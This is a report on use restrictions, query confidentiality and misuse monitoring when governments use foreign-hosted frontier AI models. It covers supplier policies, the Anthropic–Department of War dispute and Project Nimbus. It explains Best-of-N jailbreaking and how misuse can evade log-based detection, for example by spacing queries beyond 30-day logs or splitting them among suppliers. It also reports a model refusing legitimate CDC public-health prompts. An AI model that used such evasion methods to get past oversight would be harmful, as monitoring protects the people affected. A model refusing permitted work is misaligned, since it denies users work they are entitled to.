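# Use restrictions and query confidentiality when states access foreign-hosted frontier AI

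## What happens when a government queries an AI model hosted abroad?

Many governments want to use frontier AI models, the largest and most capable general-purpose systems of the day, but very few have a domestic company that builds one, so the rest use a foreign company's model. When an official types a question, a data centre in another country computes the answer, and the text of both passes through machines that foreign companies own. The company that provides the model may want to forbid some uses, such as mass surveillance or weapons work, and to check that its customer complies. But the customer does not want a foreign company, or that company's home government, to read what its ministries ask.

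The supplier is the company that develops the model and controls access to it. The supplier state is the government with legal power over that company, today usually the United States, and the recipient state is the government that uses the model. A trained model consists of numbers called weights, and anyone who has the weights and enough suitable chips can run it. Running a trained model is called inference. In this report, a query means everything the user sends and everything that comes back, including attached documents. The attachments are often the sensitive part, as when an official sends a draft treaty to be summarized.

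### Why governments use foreign models at all

Governments outside the United States and China have little choice but to query models hosted abroad if they want the best ones. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that those two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI and produced all fifty of the top-ranked foundation models. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records, gives a slightly lower estimate, with 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 ending up in the United States and about 10% in China. Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. For confidentiality, the owner can matter more than the location, because a company subject to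 American courts remains so even when its servers are in Frankfurt.

Most states cannot afford to catch up in frontier AI. According to figures collected by Woodward and Rogoyski, the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and a one-gigawatt data centre takes close to forty billion dollars of capital. Governments are trying anyway, and Chavez (2026), in *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft*, counted nearly 130 government-backed "sovereign AI" projects in more than 50 countries by January 2026, up from roughly 40 in 2024. But in the index that grew out of this count, about seventy per cent of projects have a foreign partner, and most of those partners are American. So governments keep buying foreign AI, even after a US order in June 2026 led one supplier to switch off its two most advanced models worldwide.

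A government can get access to a foreign model in five main ways:

- In the ordinary commercial service, the ministry sends its queries over the internet to data centres that the supplier, or a cloud company reselling the model, operates.
- In a regional cloud, a data centre in the recipient's own country or region answers the queries, with either the foreign cloud company or a local partner running the machines.
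- With protected hardware, the model runs inside chips designed to keep the machine's operator from reading the data.
- With an air-gapped copy, the supplier installs the model on a system that has no connection to outside networks, including the supplier's own.
- With open weights, the developer publishes the weights and the ministry runs the model itself.

Vendors market several of these arrangements as "sovereign." *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) surveys what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI sell under that label, and finds that the products often change how a country depends on these companies without ending the dependence. Open-weight models reduce dependence the most, since they can be run without the supplier's involvement, but the government gives up some capability. In a July 2026 test by British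 and American government evaluators, which Woodward and Rogoyski describe, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, while the leading American closed models averaged 28.5.

### The path of one query

Suppose an interior ministry sends 1,000,000 queries a day to a foreign model through the ordinary commercial service. Of these, 20 serve a use the supplier forbids, say, building files on opposition journalists. The other 999,980 are for routine work such as translations, budget tables and draft regulations. This hypothetical ministry is the test case for every arrangement discussed below.

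A government's query starts as plaintext (unencrypted data) on an official's computer. The official, the ministry's administrators and anyone who has broken into the machine can read it there, but no foreign company has it yet.

Before the query leaves the building, software encrypts it, typically with TLS, the protocol that also protects online banking. The telecom companies that carry the query, and anyone tapping their cables, can't read its content. They can still see its metadata, which includes the service it is going to, the time it was sent and its size.

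The query's confidentiality then depends on where it is decrypted. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by Pattern Labs, a security firm, and Anthropic, a model supplier, describes two options. The service provider's servers can decrypt the query on arrival and pass it to the model, or the sender can encrypt it so that only a protected area inside the hardware can decrypt it. The ordinary service uses the first option, which is simpler but leaves the ministry's text in plaintext on the provider's servers.

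Several parties could read a query sent to a model hosted abroad. *Security Model*, from the Canadian supplier Cohere, lists those involved in a typical hosted service: the infrastructure provider that supplies the computers, the software layer that loads and runs the model, the company that supplied the weights, and the company that operates the service as a whole. One firm can fill several of these roles. The infrastructure provider has the strongest position because it controls the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical computer among many customers. Without special protection, it "can read anything in host memory". Cohere sells that protection, so it has a reason to stress the risk, but it is uncontroversial that whoever controls the hypervisor can see what the computer is working on.

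The inference server turns the query's text into numbers and combines them with the model's weights in a huge series of multiplications to produce the answer. This arithmetic normally requires unencrypted values. Homomorphic encryption can in principle compute on data without decrypting it, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for models of this size. The query, the answer and the weights are therefore all unencrypted in working memory at the same time. Whoever controls the machine could take the ministry's secrets or the weights, which are the supplier's most valuable secret. This risk makes suppliers hesitant to put their weights on a customer's computers, and customers hesitant to put their documents on a supplier's.

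The model does not retain the query. Microsoft, whose Foundry service hosts OpenAI's models and others, describes them as stateless, meaning they store no prompts or answers. Any lasting copy comes from the systems around the model.

Those systems include safety classifiers, which are automated programs that score queries for signs of forbidden use. Microsoft's filters evaluate both the prompt and the answer while the service is still generating the text. No person reads anything at this stage, but the classifier has to work on plaintext, and its score can decide whether a person reads the query later.

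Finally there are the logs. Up to here the plaintext may have existed for only seconds, and a log can keep it for weeks. The defaults in autumn 2026 varied a good deal with the model and the seller, going by the documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic's *Covered Models*, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* and Microsoft. (Bedrock is the service through which AWS rents out other companies' models.)

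| Model and seller | What the seller stores to detect abuse | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models, from OpenAI | Logs that may hold prompts, answers and classifier results, for up to 30 days | OpenAI, unless it has agreed to exclude the customer's content |
| Claude Fable and Mythos models, from Anthropic | All prompts and answers, for at least 30 days | A small group of approved Anthropic reviewers, for example after an automated flag |
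| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, through Amazon Bedrock | All prompts and answers, for up to 30 days | AWS staff, after an automated flag |
| Most OpenAI models, through Amazon Bedrock | Only traffic that a classifier has flagged, for up to 30 days | AWS's automated systems |
| OpenAI models, through Microsoft Foundry | A sample of prompts and answers, after signs of abuse | Authorised Microsoft employees, who work in Europe if the deployment is there |

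The companies do restrict their own staff's access. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read stored conversations by default, and each access is logged in a record that reviewers cannot alter. Microsoft's reviewers need a manager's approval, and they retrieve individual queries by number instead of browsing. These rules make it less likely that an employee will read the ministry's queries out of boredom or malice. But the company can still access the text, and a ministry abroad cannot easily check that the company follows the rules.

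A customer can sometimes obtain zero data retention, meaning the supplier does not keep queries after answering them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises this to eligible business customers. Anthropic offers it to eligible customers of its Fable models for a limited time, until it can provide a scheme that stores the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account. Zero retention considerably shortens the time queries are exposed but does not eliminate the exposure, because the server still decrypts every query and Anthropic's real-time classifiers still run on all traffic.

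The answer then goes back to the ministry the way the question came, encrypted over the network and readable again on the official's screen.

### Three possible readers

Three foreign parties could read the ministry's queries, and an arrangement that shuts out one of them may not shut out the others.

The supplier can read queries when it runs the service itself or when someone gives it the logs. It also has the clearest reason to read them, because it set the use restrictions.

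A ministry that rents a model from a cloud company can often keep its queries from the model's developer, but the cloud company can read them because they pass through its machines. Microsoft states that prompts and answers in its service are not available to OpenAI, and AWS does not share the traffic it stores for abuse detection with the models' developers. However, one setting in Bedrock, AWS's model service, lets AWS retain data and share it with the developer, and certain models require that setting. A European ministry that buys Claude through AWS has mostly replaced one American company that can read its queries, Anthropic, with another, Amazon.

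The supplier state is not on the path a query takes, so it obtains queries through the companies that are, for instance with an order under the CLOUD Act. Chavez describes this American law as reaching data in a provider's possession or control wherever the provider stores it. The amount of query data a company keeps therefore matters even if the company behaves perfectly, because a court can ask for any of it.

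### Two demands that pull against each other

The supplier wants to know that no forbidden use occurs. Taken strictly, this means that none of the ministry's million queries serves a forbidden purpose, or that the supplier finds out about any that do and can act. The recipient wants no query's plaintext to reach the supplier, the cloud operator or the supplier state, either at the time or later. A stricter recipient would also want the metadata hidden, which is harder. Cohere concedes that timing, message sizes and the choice of model remain observable even with its protected hardware. An observer could learn something from a burst of long queries sent by a foreign ministry the night before a negotiation, even without reading them.

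The obvious way to meet the supplier's demand is to read the queries and store them for a while. Suppliers have a real argument for storing them, because some attacks are invisible in any single query. In Best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one request in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* makes the same argument about misuse spread over many sessions and accounts, which a system cannot piece together if it analyses each exchange and immediately deletes it. OpenAI agrees that some serious risks may show only across several interactions. The claim is more believable because it runs against both companies' commercial interests. Anthropic admits that many customers in regulated industries found stored data hard to accept.

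Each of the ministry's 20 queries could easily look like routine office work. One might be for a translation of a newspaper article, another for a list of speakers at a conference, and a third for a table of someone's travel dates. Only together do they amount to a file on a journalist. The ministry may also regard the file as legal under its own law, in which case it will not accept that there was any misuse to look for. To catch the pattern with a 30-day log, the supplier or its cloud partner would hold 30 million of the ministry's queries at any time. Of those, 600 would serve the forbidden use, and the rest would be a copy of a foreign government's working papers.

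Reading only a sample doesn't make the plan workable. If reviewers pick 1,000 of the day's queries at random, they have about a 2% chance of seeing any of the 20. To have a 95% chance, they would need to read about 139,000 queries a day, roughly one in seven of the ministry's total, and they would still have to recognise the one they found.

The obvious way to meet the recipient's demand is to seal every query so that nobody outside the ministry can ever read it. That would hide the 20 queries along with the other 999,980. The supplier could still count a million queries a day and record their times and sizes, but those records could look much the same if the ministry raised the 20 to 20,000 and kept the total constant.

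## Which uses do suppliers forbid, and do governments accept the limits?

Whether the ministry's 20 queries break any rule depends on which supplier's model it rents. Each supplier writes its own use restrictions, revises them at will and waives some for customers it trusts.

### What the policies forbid

The table compares four suppliers, using Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), the December 2024 version of Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy, and the licences of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its model weights. OpenAI's rules took effect on 20 November 2026. Anthropic's took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page that tracks such documents.

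| Supplier | Weapons | Military, intelligence and police work | Surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No designing, building or testing; no software for targeting or fire control | No general ban, but no suggesting whom to investigate, arrest or charge | No tracking of people without consent, including facial recognition, predictive policing and "battlefield management" |
| OpenAI | No development, procurement or use | Only with OpenAI's review and approval | No unauthorised monitoring or profiling; no real-time remote biometric identification in public |
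| Google | No general ban | No general ban | No tracking or monitoring without consent |
| DeepSeek, V3 licence of 2024 | Covered by the military ban | No military use "in any way" | No general ban; limits on handling personal data |
| DeepSeek, since the R1 model of 2025 | None | None | None |

The ministry's file on opposition journalists would break Anthropic's rule against compiling dossiers in order to surveil or intimidate people, and OpenAI's rule against unauthorised profiling. The two companies differ on more routine work. OpenAI's approval rule covers any "law enforcement" purpose, and an interior ministry usually runs the police, so even translating a witness statement could need permission. Anthropic has no such rule and says it excludes no industry as a whole. OpenAI is also stricter on weapons. It bans help with procurement outright, while Anthropic bans acquiring conventional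 weapons only where it is illegal, so a defence ministry comparing bids for rifles would break only OpenAI's rules.

Some suppliers' rules used to be stricter. OpenAI listed "military and warfare" among its forbidden uses until January 2024. The Intercept noticed that OpenAI had removed the words in a revision that the company's changelog describes as making the policies clearer. Google promised in 2018, after its staff protested against a Pentagon drone project, not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It dropped both promises in February 2025. DeepSeek had the most absolute ban, but then moved to the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence with no use restrictions.

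Anthropic's list of forbidden uses has grown more specific. According to Tech Edt's *Anthropic updates AI rules to address rising safety concerns*, the company once forbade weapons and "other systems designed to cause harm to or loss of human life". A 2025 revision named high-yield explosives and biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons, and the current text adds targeting, fire control and armed drones. A more detailed rule is easier to apply, but a customer's lawyers can also see more easily what it leaves out.

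### Exceptions for chosen governments

Anthropic may sign contracts that adapt the restrictions in its published policy to a government customer's mission and legal powers, if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. It did this in 2024, when it let selected agencies use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence analysis, such as exposing covert influence campaigns or giving early warning of military activity, according to its *Expanding access to Claude for government*. The bans on weapons design, censorship and malicious hacking stayed in place at the time.

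OpenAI grants exceptions case by case. Each one covers only the approved partner, use and conditions.

Foreign governments can get some of these special terms. Anthropic's clause on tailored terms doesn't mention nationality, although the terms it has described in most detail are for American agencies. In its national security principles of July 2026, OpenAI expects to work with the United States and its allies, but does not treat an alliance as sufficient. It also considers a country's democratic governance, human rights record and oversight bodies, and it may narrow or end a partnership later. By then, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), it had given Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, France, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands and EU institutions special access for cyber defence. Meta had gone further. The licence for its open-weight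 Llama models forbids military use, but Meta waived the ban for US agencies in 2024 and later extended the waiver to close allies, including NATO.

So an allied democracy has a decent chance of an exception, while other governments have less reason to expect one. Applicants also give up some confidentiality, because OpenAI reviews the proposed use and a ministry must describe its plans to a foreign company before sending any queries. An intelligence service might object to this disclosure more than to the restriction itself.

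### Anthropic and the US Department of War

The best-documented rejection of a supplier's limits came from the supplier's own government. The US Department of War, as the Defense Department has called itself since September 2025, had been using Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the facts and treats most of them as undisputed. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Department allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They still forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without a person making the decision.

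The Department had accepted these limits for some time. After 18 months of vetting, it gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance while they were in force, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. In autumn 2025, it asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the Department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended them by arguing that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law predates what AI can do with data about Americans.

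On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told Amodei in a meeting that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the Department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to drop its restrictions. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, 75 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, and on 3 March he formally designated it a supply chain risk.

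The Department had a serious argument that an army that builds a supplier's model into its operations depends on the supplier's goodwill and can't pause an operation to negotiate contract terms. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the appeal judgment at length, officials were alarmed after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a sensitive operation abroad, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that this raised concerns that the company might disable its software. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding.

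Anthropic answered that it had no back door or kill switch, and the government eventually conceded that the company had no access to Claude once it was running in a national security system. But the Department needs new versions, and Anthropic, which trains them, could in theory train the next one to refuse a task that the contract allowed. Courthouse News reported that the Pentagon feared built-in restrictions that it could not monitor. This worry is hard to dismiss, but it applies to every supplier of closed models, whether or not the supplier states its limits openly. A foreign government has more reason to worry than the Pentagon because it has much less leverage over an American company.

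Two courts reached different results under different laws. On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in San Francisco, struck down the designation made under a defence procurement statute, along with the wider ban. The judge found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI. Officials had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and they had kept negotiating with Anthropic after the designation, which treated it as a saboteur. Hegseth's alternative threat to use the Defense Production Act also weakened the government's case, because that law is for companies the country can't do without. The judge added that the Department could choose whatever AI vendor it liked.

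On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a broader 2018 law. That law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority decided that no bad motive was necessary. The test, in the words Bot Mutiny quotes, "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority also found that the Department had acted over a refused contract term, not Anthropic's opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that Congress had sabotage in mind, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between obedience and a national security label.

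The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings for the executive.

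Anthropic could not see how the Department used Claude. Claude Gov gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the system could not block anything, so Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the restrictions. The Department already had the confidentiality that a foreign ministry would want, but it still found two written prohibitions unacceptable.

### The terms OpenAI accepted

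OpenAI reached a deal with the Department on the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The first two match the limits over which Anthropic had just lost its government business. However, the contract begins by allowing "all lawful purposes", and its restrictions mostly follow existing law.

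The weapons clause in OpenAI's contract bars the Department from using the system to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Where none of these requires human control, the clause does not forbid the use. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* objects that Department policy appears to be the only one of the three that regulates autonomous weapons specifically, and that it is too vague to constrain much. The Department can also rewrite that policy. OpenAI replies that the contract fixes the laws and policies as they stood at signing. But in the published extract, the phrase "Department policy" has no date, and the only dated weapons policy appears in a sentence about testing. OpenAI may be relying on unpublished parts of the contract.

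The surveillance terms became firmer within days. In the first version, the Department agreed not to carry out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. An amendment of 2 March ruled out "intentionally" using the system to spy on Americans in the United States, including through personal data bought from commercial brokers. That closed a large gap, because American agencies can buy location and browsing data that they would otherwise need a warrant to collect. The word "intentionally" could still allow surveillance that collects Americans' data by accident. The Department also agreed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate contract.

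OpenAI argues that its safeguards make up for looser contract wording. Its models run only in the cloud, not on drones or other field devices. It operates and updates its own safety classifiers, and OpenAI engineers with security clearances work alongside the Department. The company says this lets it verify for itself that nobody crosses the red lines. OpenAI therefore accepted looser wording in return for some ability to monitor use, which Anthropic lacked under its stricter wording. It isn't obvious which approach protects people better, because classifiers can detect a breach only if the contract forbids the conduct, and a strict promise that nobody can check depends on the customer's honesty.

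A recipient state would find OpenAI's deal harder to accept than Anthropic's. The Pentagon let in an American company's staff whom the US government had vetted, but a foreign defence ministry that signed the same terms would let another country's citizens, cleared by that country's security services, work next to its classified systems.

### Project Nimbus

Israel instead wrote its objections into the contract before buying, according to press reports. Project Nimbus is a cloud computing deal worth about $1.2 billion that Google and Amazon won in 2021. It supplies Israeli ministries and the armed forces with data storage, computing and AI tools. In October 2025 the Guardian, with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, described leaked finance ministry documents that included a finalised version of the agreement.

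The reporters found two unusual terms. One barred the companies from suspending or restricting Israel's access, even if they changed their policies or decided that Israel had broken their terms of service. If the account is right, the companies' usage policies still formally apply to Israel, but the companies have given up the normal penalty for breaking them. Israeli officials had reportedly worried that employees, shareholders or activists would press the companies to pull out. That worry had some basis, since Microsoft, which lost the Nimbus bidding, disabled some services to an Israeli military unit in September 2025 after press reports of mass surveillance.

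The other term dealt with foreign court orders that require a cloud company to hand over a customer's data and forbid it to tell the customer. The documents reportedly required the companies to alert Israel anyway with a coded payment, which the reporters called the "winking mechanism". The amount was based on the telephone code of the country that received the data, so a company would pay Israel 1,000 shekels after a disclosure to the United States (+1) and 3,900 after one to Italy (+39). If the order barred the company from revealing even the country, it would pay 100,000 shekels.

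Both companies denied that they evade legal orders. Amazon said it had no process for getting around confidentiality duties attached to lawful orders. Google called the suggestion that it would dodge its obligations to the US government "categorically wrong". It has also said that its ordinary terms and acceptable use policy govern Nimbus, and that the contract isn't aimed at classified or military work related to weapons or intelligence. Israel's finance ministry dismissed as baseless the claim that the contract makes companies break the law. These statements don't establish what the contract contains, because a company can truthfully deny having broken the law if it has never had to make a payment or would refuse to make one.

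Nimbus mainly shows how much a government's bargaining power matters. Israel had a large contract to award, several bidders and a clear idea of what it feared, whereas a small ministry that subscribes to a chatbot through a reseller gets the standard terms.

### Where military use and surveillance begin

Even when a government accepts a ban on military use and surveillance in good faith, its officials will find it difficult to work out what the ban covers, because the same text from a general-purpose language model can serve a hospital or an artillery battery. By contrast, exporters of nuclear fuel can attach a no-military-use pledge to material that inspectors can weigh.

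Translation is the simplest example of a task that a supplier may allow or forbid depending on the purpose and the customer. An official might ask a model to translate an Arabic phone call into English. The call could be to an emergency line, evidence in a fraud trial or an intercept used to choose a missile target, and the model does the same work each time. Anthropic's standard rules probably forbid translating the intercept, because that helps track a person through their communications without consent, but Anthropic allows its intelligence customers to translate it.

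Logistics queries are hard to classify because armies also need ordinary goods. Anthropic's list concentrates on designing, building and aiming weapons, so planning the fastest route for 40 trucks doesn't count as weapons work under that list, even if the trucks carry shells instead of flour. OpenAI's ban on weapons "use" might cover the shells, and its approval rule for national security purposes would also cover flour meant for soldiers. The model has no information about the cargo unless somebody mentions it.

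Border control mixes permitted and forbidden tasks in one office:

- Estimating how many people cross a river each week is aggregated analysis, which Anthropic allows.
- Following one family from drone footage is tracking without consent, which it forbids.
- Recommending whether to grant the family asylum is allowed if a qualified person reviews the recommendation and the family learns that AI was involved.
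- Matching faces at a passport gate is unclear. Anthropic names facial recognition as a form of forbidden tracking but permits analysis that people have agreed to, and a traveller who must use the gate to get home has agreed only in a thin sense.

Better definitions help a little. OpenAI gave up on separating offence from defence because the same capability can count as either, depending on its purpose and context. It also reviews targeting systems rather than banning them outright, considering how close they come to the use of force and whether people can manage them effectively. This approach is sensible, but it replaces a rule with a judgment about the customer's whole operation, which the company may not be able to see.

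Broad rules can also block legitimate work. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the commercial version of Claude in 2025, and the model refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Disease control and germ warfare overlap enough that a cautious safeguard will sometimes block legitimate users, and a foreign health ministry may wait longer than a US agency for a fix.

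Most of the difficulty arises because suppliers forbid uses, and a use is defined by its purpose as well as the activity. The ministry's 20 queries contain the activities, but the purpose may not appear in any of them.

### Whose citizens the limits protect

On paper, the standard policies protect everyone equally. Anthropic's forbids tracking "a person", wherever that person lives. The special terms for the US government protect fewer people. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans, and OpenAI's amendment covers "U.S. persons and nationals", so both companies' terms leave room for intelligence work aimed at foreigners.

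OpenAI's general principles instead define domestic mass surveillance by jurisdiction, as a government's surveillance of its own population or of others within its borders. If a French ministry used ChatGPT to monitor people in France en masse, it would break the principle. If the US Department of War monitored the same people from Virginia, it would not break the principle or OpenAI's published surveillance clauses, as long as it followed American law and had a defined foreign intelligence purpose. If the French ministry monitored Americans in Ohio, that would not count as "domestic" surveillance either, though OpenAI would be unlikely to approve it.

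It is reasonable to restrict domestic surveillance more than foreign surveillance, because a government can arrest, tax and silence its own residents and has much less power over people abroad. OpenAI argues that mass surveillance at home damages the relationship on which democratic accountability depends, and that states generally accept a need for foreign intelligence. But Amodei's argument that surveillance law did not anticipate AI applies at least as well to foreigners, who already have weaker protection under American law. A recipient state is also likely to notice that the company that forbids it to watch its own population sells the same technology to a foreign agency that may watch that population.

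### Who should decide

Suppliers have three decent arguments for a right to refuse. First, they know how their models fail, and a manufacturer that believes its product will kill the wrong people has a duty to say so and arguably not to sell it for that purpose. Second, legislatures are slow, so for some years the supplier's policy may be the only rule on a new capability. Third, the customer remains free to go elsewhere. Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another vendor, so it is hard to describe the two limits as a veto over American defence.

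The case for the government starts from accountability. Voters can remove a defence minister, but nobody elected Dario Amodei or Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. A company can also change its policy overnight, for commercial reasons or under staff pressure, without answering to a parliament. The companies concede much of this. Amodei has said publicly that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions. OpenAI wants the democratic process to settle the most consequential questions and supports legislation on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

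Much of the disagreement depends on whether the customer has alternatives. With several good suppliers, one company's refusal is an ordinary commercial decision, and the government can buy from a rival, as the Pentagon did. If one company's model were far ahead of all others, its usage policy would begin to work like a law that nobody had voted for. The D.C. Circuit's ruling raises the opposite concern, that a government able to exclude a supplier from defence work for insisting on a contract term can make refusal so expensive that the right to refuse means little.

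The democratic argument gets weaker for both sides when the customer is a foreign government. An American company that restricts an elected European government is overruling voters who have no say over the company or over Congress. But "all lawful uses" is also a much weaker safeguard in a country where the government controls the courts. If local law allows the interior ministry to keep a file on journalists, a supplier that promises to respect that law has promised to help. Without such a promise, the supplier has to decide for itself which foreign laws to respect. OpenAI already makes that decision for each customer through its eligibility test.

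## How do suppliers detect forbidden uses, and what do they see?

In an ordinary hosted service, the supplier uses classifiers and stored logs to detect forbidden uses. It also runs software over the logs to look for patterns, and its employees read what the software flags. If they find a forbidden use, the supplier warns the customer or cuts off the account.

### From one query to a suspended account

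Safety classifiers act while the user is waiting for an answer. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Fable 5's classifiers as separate AI systems that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). When a classifier detects one, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic had deliberately made the classifiers cautious, so they also caught some harmless requests.

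These classifiers work well on the subjects Anthropic built them to detect. When one of its outside partners sent single requests for help with cyberattacks, Fable complied with none, even when the testers used publicly known jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to ignore its restrictions). But surveillance isn't one of the listed subjects. If the interior ministry asked for a table of a journalist's travel dates, detection would depend on Anthropic's other safety systems and on the logs, because these classifiers aren't built to flag such a request.

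If the company stores logs, it can search the previous weeks for people who had already used a newly discovered jailbreak. It can also look through the harmless queries that its classifiers blocked and correct the classifiers.

The number of queries the company's staff read depends mostly on false alarms. Suppose a surveillance classifier caught all 20 of the ministry's forbidden queries each day and wrongly flagged one in a thousand of its roughly one million others. Reviewers would receive about 1,020 queries a day, and about 1,000 of them would be legitimate government work. Those 1,000 would also be more sensitive than average, because the legitimate queries that most resemble surveillance involve material such as police files and asylum interviews.

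If AWS suspects a violation, it may start by emailing the address on the customer's account to ask about it. It can suspend access to one model or to its whole Bedrock service if the customer breaks the terms or doesn't reply. A ministry that receives such an email therefore has to explain its work to Amazon, and could lose access for not replying even if it has done nothing wrong. AWS may also report images of apparent child sexual abuse to an American clearing house or another authority, so a police unit that uploads seized images for analysis could have them reported abroad.

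### Misuse that only a pattern reveals

Best-of-N jailbreaking sends hundreds of variations of one request, so even a small chance of success on each attempt becomes a large chance overall. If a safeguard stops 99.5% of attempts, and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 500 attempts has about a 92% chance of at least one success. The supplier can notice the series much more easily than any one attempt, because ordinary users hardly ever rephrase the same question 500 times.

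In other cases each query is harmless and only the combination is forbidden, as with the ministry's file on journalists. Anthropic says its classifiers can detect some campaigns, such as state-sponsored espionage and data extortion, only by analysing many requests together. Someone using a customer's stolen password can be even harder to detect, because their questions may be ordinary. Anthropic has seen attackers use stolen business credentials, and argues that it can hardly detect them without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. Such monitoring also protects the customer, which could be a ministry whose account a foreign spy has taken over.

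To find a pattern, the company must be able to link the queries, so it must know which account sent each one and still have the text. If an official adds one fact to a file every five weeks, a 30-day log never contains two of those queries at once. Officials can also spread the work over several suppliers. If the ministry divided its 20 queries evenly among four suppliers, each would see five. OpenAI's October threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), notes that more and more of the groups OpenAI catches appear to use several companies' models.

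### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began to require that every query to its most capable models be stored for at least 30 days, even for organisations whose contracts had promised zero data retention. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), an analysis for corporate buyers, warned that using one of these models voids such an agreement for that traffic, with no way to opt out. Customers could keep their old terms only by staying with older models. The rule first applied to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and by November Anthropic listed six models under it, up to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

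The rule also applies on other companies' clouds, including GovCloud, Amazon's separate cloud for US agencies and regulated industries. When Fable 5.1 became available there, AWS (2026) noted that Anthropic's retention and review policies apply wherever it offers such models.

Since June, at least one partner cloud, Amazon's, has changed who holds the stored text. At launch, AWS required customers to turn on a setting that let it share their queries with Anthropic, and warned that the data would leave its "data and security boundary". Anthropic's help page, however, described the retained data as stored inside AWS. Securosis' *AWS destroyed the value proposition for Bedrock*, by a cloud security researcher, pointed out that both could be true if Anthropic's reviewers read the text inside AWS. According to the current documentation, AWS keeps the text, its own staff do any review, and the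 old sharing setting no longer sends anything to a model's developer.

A ministry that uses Fable 5 through Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, gets much less protection. Microsoft warns that the model's developer, Anthropic, controls how it stores the data and that processing may take place outside the customer's region. A European ministry's queries to the same model can therefore end up with Amazon in Europe or with Anthropic elsewhere, depending on which product an administrator turned on.

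Anthropic's main reason for the rule is that it doubts any company can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It tries instead to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive and to catch successful ones quickly, and it needs the logs to catch them. Anthropic defended the rule in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued three days after the launch, when the US government had ordered it to cut off foreign users over a suspected jailbreak. The company admitted there that the rule was commercially costly, but it was under government pressure over its safeguards and so also had an obvious interest in showing how closely it monitors use.

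Anthropic restricts and logs its reviewers' access to the text, and it has promised not to train models on the data or use it for anything except safety. Eligible customers can add encryption keys that they manage themselves and get a record of who looked at their data.

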